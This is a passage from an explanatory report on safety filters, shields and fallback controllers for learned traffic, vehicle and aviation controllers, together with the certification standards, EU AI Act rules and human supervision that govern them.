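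A shield of this kind may block some harmless actions because the program could not prove them safe. It never allows a dangerous action, provided the model covers everything the real system can do. If the model of the junction leaves out fire engines, and one keeps the main road's light green for a minute just before the deadline, the shield will fail to enforce its rule.

Some shields limit risk over a whole journey. The shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives each simulated drive a budget for getting close to other vehicles. At each step, it divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action estimated to use more than that share. It also lowers the limit in dense or changing traffic. Across four driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.0822 without the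 shield and 0.0069 with it.

Even without the adjustment for traffic, dividing the budget this way makes the shield more permissive over time. With 10 units for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the policy uses 0.05 at each of the first 50 steps, 7.5 units remain for the other 50, and the limit rises to 0.15. The shield also assumes that some action always meets the limit. The results for merging traffic need particular caution. In the most changeable conditions, the collision rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. In several conditions, the collision rate and the minimum distance also share the same digits, such as 0.1992 and 19.92, which may be a copying error.

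### Control barrier functions

A car's gap and speed vary continuously, so a finite list of states would be either very long or very coarse. A control barrier function avoids the list. It is a function h of the state that stays non-negative inside a safe region, for example the gap to the car ahead minus the smallest acceptable gap. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

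Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the margin may shrink. With α = 0.5 per second, a car whose gap is 20 metres longer than the minimum may close in at up to 10 metres per second, and one whose gap is 2 metres longer may close in at up to 1 metre per second. At the minimum gap, h is zero and the margin may not shrink, so h cannot become negative.

The accelerator and brakes change a vehicle's acceleration, which only gradually changes its speed, so a filter for them needs a second-order version of the rule. Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, derived one for a simulated truck. It amounts to a limit on the truck's acceleration:

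$$a_{\text{own}}\le a_{\text{ahead}}+k_1(z-z_0)+k_2(v_{\text{ahead}}-v_{\text{own}})$$

The gap is z, the minimum gap is z₀, and the researchers set k₁ to 0.2 and k₂ to 5. Suppose the truck is 40 metres above its minimum gap and closing at 2 metres per second on a vehicle that keeps a steady speed. The limit is 0.2 × 40 − 5 × 2 = −2, so the truck has to brake at 2 metres per second squared or harder. If the policy requests an acceleration of 0.5, the filter replaces it with the closest allowed value:

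$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\,(a-a_{\text{policy}})^2\quad\text{subject to the limit above}$$

The result is −2. With a margin of 60 metres, the limit would be +2, and the policy's request would pass unchanged.

The formula can also call for far harder braking than any truck can manage. With a margin of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, for example, the limit is −21. The filter therefore has to act early enough to keep the truck out of such situations. To check this, Hailemichael and colleagues simulated the worst case, with the heaviest load, the steepest descent, the highest speed and a leader braking as hard as possible. If the truck came too close to the leader, the designer would have to change k₁ and k₂.

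### Filtering compared with penalties

The same study compared the filter with a penalty in the reward. The penalized policy had no filter and lost 1 point when the truck came closer than the minimum gap and 10 points when it crashed. The study also tested a conventional cruise control with a fixed formula.

| Controller | Highway, miles per gallon | Highway, average gap | City, miles per gallon | City, average gap |
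|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 8.6 | 95 m | 6.8 | 42 m |
| RL with filter | 9.3 | 74 m | 7.35 | 39 m |
| RL with penalties | 9.31 | 73 m | 7.38 | 38 m |

After training, the two learned controllers were practically equal. During training, the truck with the filter never came closer than the minimum gap, while a policy trained with penalties has to crash, or nearly crash, to learn from the penalty. Those crashes harm nobody if the policy learns in a simulator and is frozen before use. The filter is still useful in service because it can correct actions in situations that never arose in training.

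Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, tested cruise control that had to stay between 1 and 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, with and without a filter. Like a shield, the filter used an advance calculation of which states make breaking the rule unavoidable, but it handled continuous speeds and distances. With the filter, the controller never broke the rule in 20 training experiments. Without it, the controller broke the rule often at first and occasionally even after training. Each correction took about 30 milliseconds to calculate, well within the half-second between decisions.

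The rule also counted a gap of more than 2 seconds as a violation, so the filter would have made the car catch up, although a larger gap is normally safer.

Cautious filters can reduce performance, though. When the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed, the first truck filter makes the truck brake once its closing speed exceeds 4% of its margin per second, or 2 metres per second at a margin of 50 metres. Hailemichael, Ayalew and Ivanco (2024), in *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control*, based a new filter on braking distance. With the same margin, it would let a truck approach a stationary vehicle at up to 15 metres per second. The policy collected more reward with the new filter than with the older type, because it followed the driver's requests more closely. The truck still never came within 2 metres of the vehicle ahead. It achieved 7.4 miles per gallon, against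 6.875 for a model-based controller without RL.

### What the braking proof assumes

The guarantee for the new filter assumes that the leader never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared and that the truck can brake at 2.27. The truck can then stop in a shorter distance than the leader, so at equal speeds any gap above the minimum is enough. But a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared or more. Braking at 6 from 20 metres per second, it would stop in 33 metres while the truck would need 88, so the truck would have to be 55 metres behind even if it reacted instantly. Li and colleagues took their limit on the leader's acceleration, 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction, from a standard city driving cycle, which contains no emergency stops.

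For two vehicles in general, the gap needed to avoid a collision is

$$d=v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{ahead}}^2}{2b_{\text{ahead}}}$$

where t is the reaction time and b is how hard each vehicle brakes. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second behind one at 25, reacts in 0.5 seconds, and both can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 15 + 75 − 52 = 38 metres. On a wet road where both can brake at only 3, it needs 15 + 150 − 104 = 61 metres.

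A filter that kept the 38-metre gap on the wet road would follow its rule and still let the car hit the one in front. The collision would happen about six seconds after the leader began to brake, at a closing speed of 6.5 metres per second (23 kilometres per hour). The proof is still correct for a dry road but does not cover a wet one. If only the following car has poor grip, because of worn tyres for example, it needs a gap of 113 metres.

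A designer could assume the worst grip at all times, but then the car would leave a 61-metre gap even on dry roads, and other drivers would move into it. If the car instead estimates the grip as it drives, the guarantee depends on that estimate.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described in the 1990s, leaves an untrusted controller in charge until the system gets close to danger, then hands over to a simpler controller that engineers trust. It does not correct individual actions. The switch has to happen early enough for the trusted controller to recover. If traffic would slow by another 1 metre per second after the handover, and engineers regard 3 metres per second as a failure, the switch has to happen by the time traffic slows to 4 metres per second.

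*RADICS*, by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, applied this idea to a simulated grid of four junctions. The trusted controller was a fixed timer, set so that each car should wait at most once at a junction. The learned policy had trained with 500 vehicles an hour arriving on each of eight roads, and was about 10% better than the timer in that traffic. A monitor switched to the timer when the average speed fell below 4 metres per second. It switched back once the speed exceeded 5 metres per second and at least 60 seconds had passed since the handover.

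A monitor like this reacts only after traffic has slowed, so RADICS adds a forecast. Every ten seconds, it uses recent arrivals to simulate the next 100 seconds with the policy in charge, and it switches early if the predicted speed is too low.

The researchers then cut the traffic on seven of the eight roads to 100 vehicles an hour for five minutes. This should have made the task easier, but the learned policy had never encountered such uneven traffic. These are the average speeds in metres per second:

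| Controller | Before | During the change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
| Learned policy alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| Policy with speed monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| Policy with monitor and forecast | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

With the speed monitor alone, control switched back and forth between the timer and the policy. The timer restored the speed, the policy took over, and traffic slowed again. The forecast prevented this by showing that the policy would still fail. Over the whole run, traffic averaged 5.94 metres per second under the full system, 5% faster than under the timer.

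Wheatman and colleagues claim that if the fallback is an existing method that people already accept, the combined system will perform at least as well as that method in the worst case. Their own results cast doubt on this, because the full system was 14% slower than the timer would have been during the five minutes of uneven traffic. A fallback controller starts with the queues that the policy has built up, which might never have formed if the fallback had been in control throughout.

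Average speed is also a poor measure of danger. In Pan and colleagues' motorway experiments, parking a few cars on a ramp raised the average speed. A policy that held one side street at red indefinitely might never trigger the switch.

RADICS requires that no single decision can cause a total failure and that a safe alternative exists. Wheatman and colleagues say the first condition probably rules out self-driving cars. The method suits traffic signals much better because queues grow over minutes. However, the conflict monitor must separately handle the one kind of signal change that could cause an immediate crash.

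### Can safety and performance be separated?

If a safety layer handled all the dangers, engineers could train a policy purely for performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not make the policy worse, although many researchers have assumed it would.

Their theorem concerns a perfect filter. Such a filter replaces every action that would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can still avoid failure for ever, and it leaves every other action alone. The result is

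$$\max_{\pi}\,J_{\text{filtered}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi\ \text{always safe}}J(\pi)$$

The left side is the highest expected reward of any policy whose actions go through the filter, and the right side is the highest expected reward of any policy that is always safe without it. The filter can be treated as part of the environment. It never changes the actions of a policy that is always safe, so that policy earns the same reward with or without it. Any other policy, once the filter has corrected it, behaves like a safe one. The two maxima are therefore equal. A training algorithm that finds the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find it with the filter in place, and will cause no failures while it learns.

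Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot car that had to reach a goal between pillars or drive around a circle inside walls. One of their filters simulates each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and accepts the action only if the car would come to rest safely. With this filter, the car broke no safety rule in any of five training runs on either task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered policies. On the circle it also learned faster, because it spent no training time hitting the walls.

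The theorem assumes that the filter uses the exact boundary between states that allow an escape and states that do not. If the filter's safe region is too small, it may block the best policy, and if the region is too large, it allows failures. Engineers can calculate the boundary exactly only for problems with up to about six continuous quantities. Describing one car following another takes three, the gap and the two speeds. Adding a vehicle behind and one in the next lane, each with a position and a speed, brings the total to seven. For larger problems, Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the boundary. The resulting filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

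The theorem also assumes that the effects of actions never change. Rain, worn brakes and a heavier load break this assumption, and each moves the boundary.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts from a weaker assumption. The program learns a model of the system from experience and estimates how uncertain that model is. It accepts an action only if a backup controller could very probably return the system to a known safe region. The guaranteed probability of staying safe falls as the permitted risks of individual steps add up. For a signal with a decision every ten seconds, a risk of one in a million per step adds up to 1 after 116 days, at which point nothing is guaranteed. Designers can keep the total small by making the permitted risk shrink over time, but the test for accepting actions then has to become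 steadily stricter. The method also takes the backup controller and its safe region as given, though these are often the hardest parts to provide.

All these filters need correct measurements. In the truck's formula, k₂ is 5, so an error of 1 metre per second in the relative speed changes the permitted acceleration by 5 metres per second squared. The formula also contains the leader's acceleration, which a radar must estimate from successive speed readings. If the radar misses a stopped car, the policy and the filter both act as if the road were clear. A conflict monitor is less exposed because it takes its own measurements from the lamp wires. A car's filter would need a separate sensor to get similar protection.

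### Policies that depend on the filter

Under the separation theorem, two policies count as equal if the filter turns their requests into the same actions. Suppose the highest safe acceleration is 1 metre per second squared. A policy that requests 1 and a policy that requests 3 both produce 1, so they earn the same reward, and training does not favour the first. If the filter later fails, or an engineer removes it, the second policy accelerates at 3. The theorem therefore requires the same filter in service as in training.

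Li and colleagues' method makes this kind of dependence possible. It credits the reward from the corrected action to the action the policy requested, so the policy's training data doesn't show that the action was corrected. They suggest this may help training find the best policy.

In practice, a policy may still learn to avoid triggering the filter. In earlier work on a driver assistance system, Hailemichael and colleagues found that the filter's corrections became small and infrequent after training, because being corrected usually lowered the reward. The filter also protected against human error in simulation, where a distracted driver who ignored the closing speed until 50 metres from the vehicle ahead crashed only without the filter.

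Designers can discourage a policy from relying on the filter by penalising it each time the filter intervenes, as the Aachen researchers did with the monitor on their engine. Krasowski and colleagues found that such a penalty also improved training. Like any penalty, however, it cannot guarantee that the policy is safe without the filter.

### Filters that stop everything

A filter can also be so restrictive that the controller cannot do its job. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour pass in one lane at 25 metres per second. Their fronts are 45 metres apart, which leaves about 40 metres of clear road between vehicles. A car 5 metres long wants to join at the same speed. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and if all the vehicles can brake equally hard, it needs 12.5 metres ahead and 12.5 behind. Including its own length, that is 30 metres, so it fits. If the filter must allow for a vehicle in front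 braking at 8 metres per second squared while the one behind brakes at only 6, each distance grows to 25.5 metres. The car then needs 56 metres and has to wait on the ramp for a larger gap.

This would count as no loss of performance under the separation theorem, which compares the policy only with others that obey the same rule. If every policy that obeys the rule has to wait, then waiting is optimal. The theorem therefore can't be used to judge whether the rule is too strict.

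One response is to relax the rule. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often settle for "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle must not cause a collision but may be in one that another driver makes unavoidable. The joining car could then assume that the driver behind will brake properly. More cars would get onto the motorway, but some of them would be in crashes that the proof does not rule out.

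### When stopping is not safe

The robot car's perfect record depended on a stopped robot being safe. A traffic signal can similarly fall back to flashing red, although the junction then works as an all-way stop and carries much less traffic. An engine can usually reduce its power. But a car that stops in its lane on a motorway is safe only if every driver approaching from behind avoids it. To stop safely, it needs a hard shoulder or a gap in the next lane, and in dense traffic it may have neither. A driver can take over, but only after several seconds, and the filter has to keep the car safe until then.

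An aeroplane in flight cannot stop. It can circle, but only until its fuel runs low, and at 120 metres per second and a bank of 25 degrees the circle is about 6.3 kilometres across. That is wider than the three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) that Brittain and Wei's simulated controller had to keep between aircraft, so a circling aircraft may come too close to its neighbours. ACAS X has no safe state to return to either, and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

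Air traffic controllers prepare a fallback in advance by leaving aircraft on paths that will stay apart without further instructions, as the NATS instructors required. A safety layer could reject any instruction that would not leave aircraft on such paths, so that a human controller would have time to take over.

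## Certification, law and supervision in service

Before a controller or its safety layer goes into service, somebody usually has to accept evidence that it is safe enough. For an airliner this is an aviation authority, for a car sold in Europe it is a national type-approval authority, and for a traffic signal it is often just the road agency that buys it. These bodies developed their methods for rules written by engineers, and a learned policy has trouble meeting their usual requirements.

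### What a certifier asks for

A certifier wants to trace every part of a program to a written requirement, and every requirement to a test. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, an inspector can ask why any line of code is there. Nobody could answer that question for any of the adjustable numbers in the Aachen engine policy. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) draws the same contrast between functions that a program infers from data and functions that engineers code from requirements.

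For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires tests that exercise every branch in the code. This works well for a rule such as "if the queue exceeds thirty, switch", which has two branches. But a neural network does nearly the same multiplications and additions whatever its input, so a handful of tests can exercise all of its code and leave almost all of its behaviour unexamined.

Certifiers also want limits on what a program can do and how long it takes. A frozen policy that always takes its highest-rated action gives the same output for the same input, so EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, overstates the problem for such a policy when it refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI. The policy also does the same number of calculations each time, which makes its running time easier to bound than that of model predictive control. A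 few lines of code can keep its output within a permitted range. It is harder to show what the policy does within that range on untested inputs.

### How long a test has to last

Evidence about rare events is the hardest to supply. Suppose a controller fails at random, on average once in N hours. The chance that it gets through a test of t hours without failing is $e^{-t/N}$. To be 95% confident that a controller fails less often than that, engineers need a test so long that this chance is only 5%:

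$$e^{-t/N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=N\ln 20\approx 3N$$

| Target | Hours needed without a failure | What this would take |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: under one harmful failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 100 junctions for 125 days |
| Car: under one fatal crash in 100 million miles, at 30 miles per hour | 10 million | 1,000 cars, two hours a day, for 14 years |
| Airliner: under one catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion | All the world's jet airliners for 40 years |

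A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3N to about 4.7N hours. The formula applies only if the test resembles ordinary service. A hundred junctions tested from April to early August would accumulate 300,000 hours without any snow.

The policy must also stay the same throughout. If 100 junctions shared a policy that changed every week, each version would run for a total of 16,800 hours, enough to show only that it fails less often than once in 5,600 hours.

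Engineers reach very low failure rates for airliners without running three-billion-hour tests, partly by combining parts that fail independently. If a policy and a separate monitor each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, and testing each takes only 300,000 hours. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and they are not if the policy and monitor share a radar.

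### Road vehicles

Three ISO documents cover different ways a car's electronics can cause harm. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor wire or a software error. ISO 21448 covers designs that work as intended but aren't good enough, such as radar software that ignores stationary objects. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including how to choose training data and how to argue that a trained model is safe.

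ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could cope. The standard lets designers split a strict requirement between independent parts. In a car with learned cruise control, they could assign the whole requirement not to hit the car ahead to a conventional monitor, so that the policy would have to meet only ordinary quality standards. This makes a learned policy much easier to approve, but the monitor covers only the hazards its designers listed. None of the three documents requires string stability, so a car can comply with all of them even if it turns a small slowdown into a traffic jam.

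These standards are voluntary, although manufacturers use them as evidence. European law requires vehicles to be approved before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall later. Since the Volkswagen scandal, European emissions law has also required road tests and a description of every strategy that changes how the engine controls its emissions. An engineer can write that description from a calibration map, but if the controller is a neural network, the manufacturer might not know all the conditions in which its behaviour changes.

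### Aviation

SAE International and EUROCAE's joint report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. The committee that wrote the report, formed in 2019, is now writing a new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, and opened a draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE's own list gave the end of December. The final version does not appear to be out yet.

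EASA's 2024 concept paper largely replaces tracing code with checking data. The developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the training and test data cover them, and checks the trained network on data it has not seen. An RL policy has no fixed data set, because its own actions determine what it experiences in the simulator, so its developers would have to provide evidence about the simulator and the reward instead. The concept paper left detailed guidance on RL for later. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a wider technical scope and a third issue of the concept paper among the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027.

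EASA has also proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that they are meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. They would therefore not be enough to approve a policy that separated aircraft by itself. EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to build the specifications into the rules for particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

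The US FAA published a roadmap in 2024 but has no equivalent set of rules. It plans to start with lower-risk uses and extend approval as experience grows. ACAS X did not have to wait for such rules, because its designers could present a fixed table and conventional software.

### Traffic signals

Signal standards mostly concern the equipment. NEMA TS 2 in the United States and EN 12675 in Europe specify how a cabinet must respond to dangerous faults such as conflicting greens. National manuals add timing rules. The American manual recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds and forbids changing its length between cycles within a timing plan.

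These rules are the same however the controller chooses the phase, so an agency can generally install a learned policy without special approval as long as the cabinet complies. That is reasonable for conflicting greens, which the cabinet prevents whatever the policy selects. But nobody outside the agency has to check whether the policy keeps a side street waiting too long or blocks the next junction.

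### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in the management of road traffic, which are listed in Annex III. The Act does not apply to systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it does not cover ordinary actuated control.

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used solely to optimise performance, in ways unrelated to safety, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

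It is debatable whether a learned signal policy fits this definition. Its purpose is to shorten queues, and the conflict monitor blocks its most dangerous requests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) tell assessors to take such backups into account. But they also list AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system, and a related example mentions gridlock that delays ambulances. Software that analyses traffic but does not change the signals is outside the category. In Europe, a tool like Amap's, which suggests timings to the police, would therefore probably not face the duties that apply to a policy that chooses phases directly. The draft is two months older than the final definition, and ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026),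 a law firm's summary, notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

The European Commission also interprets the category as covering only road authorities and operators that a member state has designated as critical entities under a separate directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another, and the authority does not have to tell its supplier which classification applies.

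The supplier of a high-risk controller has to manage its risks, document it, ensure that it keeps logs and enable people to oversee it. The documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise, so the reward will at least be written down. But suppliers of traffic systems assess their own compliance, and no outsider has to confirm that the reward serves the true objective. The rules on data quality apply "whenever such data sets are used", which may exclude much of the simulator data used to train a policy.

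The law mostly does not cover unfair waits. The Commission's draft excludes components that serve only to prevent non-physical harm, and the Act exempts traffic systems from its assessment of effects on fundamental rights. A signal that kept pedestrians waiting for 14 minutes would probably raise no issue under these rules unless it endangered someone.

Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that wants to retrain its policy every year will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption gives the agency a reason to keep an outdated policy.

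Cars and civil aircraft come under a different part of the Act, and few of its articles apply to them directly. The EU plans to add corresponding requirements to the laws for each sector. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes many of its aviation rules. It also lets member states permit real-world tests of such products under a plan agreed with the authority.

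### Which rules allow learning in service

| Rules | May the controller keep learning after approval? |
|---|---|
| European vehicle approval | Only within the approved software; under UN Regulation 156, an update that affects approved characteristics goes back to the authority |
| EASA's concept paper | No, it covers models that developers freeze before approval |
| ARP6983/ED-324, in draft | No, it covers models trained offline |
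| FAA roadmap | Not yet; it separates "learned" from "learning" AI and treats the second as a harder problem |
| Signal equipment standards | They do not address it |
| EU AI Act | Yes, without a new assessment if the supplier set out the changes in advance |

The AI Act's condition could work well for signals if suppliers keep the permitted changes small. Suppose a controller may lengthen or shorten each of four greens in an approved plan by up to 5 whole seconds. That allows 11⁴, or 14,641, plans, and engineers could simulate every one before approval. An ECU's fuel correction works similarly, adapting within limits engineers have already tested. A policy that could change any of its thousands of parameters would have far too many possible versions to test.

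### From shadow operation to full service

A cautious agency can begin with shadow operation, as the Bluebird partners planned to do. The new policy makes requests while the old controller still runs the lights. Engineers can then find broken inputs, late outputs and forbidden requests at no risk to the public, but they cannot learn how traffic would respond to the policy. If the policy requests a switch and the real signal stays green, the next queue results from the old controller's decision.

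The next stage might be one junction in quiet hours with an engineer present, then the whole day, then the neighbouring junctions. Each increase needs its own test because controllers that work well alone may interfere with each other. The agency also has to decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as any pedestrian waiting more than three minutes, or it may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

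Detecting a small change in delay can take months. Suppose average delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%, and the agency alternates daily between the old controller and the new one. The agency needs about 63 days of each, or four months in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5%.

Logs make it possible to investigate failures. A useful record contains the policy's inputs, the action it selected, what the cabinet did, and the version of the policy that was running. The log should also include quantities missing from the reward, such as the longest wait. Storage is not an obstacle, since a junction that logs one kilobyte for each decision, with a decision every ten seconds, produces about 3 gigabytes a year.

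When engineers change the policy, they can run the new version through the same tests as the old one, install it at a few junctions first and keep the old version ready. Restoring the old version takes seconds at a signal, although any queues the bad version caused will remain. It can be harder in a car, where engineers may have adjusted other functions to suit the new version.

### What a person can notice and override

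How much human supervision can achieve depends on how quickly a bad action does harm.

| Controller | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Under 0.1 seconds between cycles | Nothing in time; a driver may notice a warning light later |
| Cruise control | Often one or two seconds | Brake, if already watching the road |
| Collision avoidance in aircraft | About five seconds to respond | Follow the advisory, with no time to check it |
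| Traffic signal | Usually minutes | Return the junction to a fixed plan |
| Air traffic sector | Several minutes | Reject an instruction, after understanding the plan behind it |

Traffic signals are harder to supervise than they look, because a control room may have hundreds of them. If three operators share 500 junctions and look at each for 30 seconds, a full round takes 83 minutes. They therefore need alarms, but alarms for rare faults are mostly false. Suppose each junction develops a serious fault once in 10,000 hours and has a false alarm in 1% of hours. The operators then get five false alarms an hour and one real fault every 20 hours, or about 100 false alarms for each real one. They will probably start ignoring the alarms. Anomaly detectors that flag any unusual behaviour would have the same problem.

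An alarm that sounds only after ten minutes of trouble would be wrong less often, and at a junction ten minutes is usually soon enough. The alarm should not depend on the policy's own detectors, which detected no queue in the simulated failure in Cologne.

### The cost of strict approval and the cost of delay

There is good reason for strict approval, because a mistake in a shared policy can affect a thousand junctions at once, whereas a timing engineer's mistake usually affects one. Lax approval can also cause longer delays than it saves. American regulators, for example, grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes.

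But strict standards also have victims, who are harder to identify. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save more lives in most scenarios than waiting until they were nearly perfect. It is hard to know when a car has reached that point, because detecting a 10% difference in fatal crashes would take far longer than the 14 years in the testing example.

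Approving a better signal controller late mostly wastes time and fuel. Suppose the controller saves each driver 5 seconds of idling, and a city has 1,000 junctions with 20,000 vehicles a day at each. Delaying approval by a year then wastes about 10 million vehicle-hours. If an idling engine burns 0.6 litres of petrol an hour, the delay also adds about 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At an assumed $15 an hour, the lost time is worth $150 million, about the same as 13 lives at the value the US Department of Transportation used in 2020. On these figures, a regulator who considered only crashes would be too cautious.

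The calculation is relevant only if the 5 seconds are saved relative to the best conventional alternative. Retiming all 1,000 junctions would cost at most about $5 million at the prices Miovision gives, needs no new kind of approval, and might save much of the same time. In the engine experiments, the learned policies barely improved on a carmaker's own calibration, so the public would lose very little by waiting for better evidence there. The argument against waiting is strongest where a learned controller clearly beats a well-tuned conventional one and a separate device prevents its worst failures.

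Approval rules can also delay repairs. If engineers find that a policy neglects pedestrians, a requirement to repeat every test would keep the faulty version running for months. Regulators could avoid this by letting an agency return to an earlier approved version immediately and requiring new tests only for changes that give the policy more freedom.
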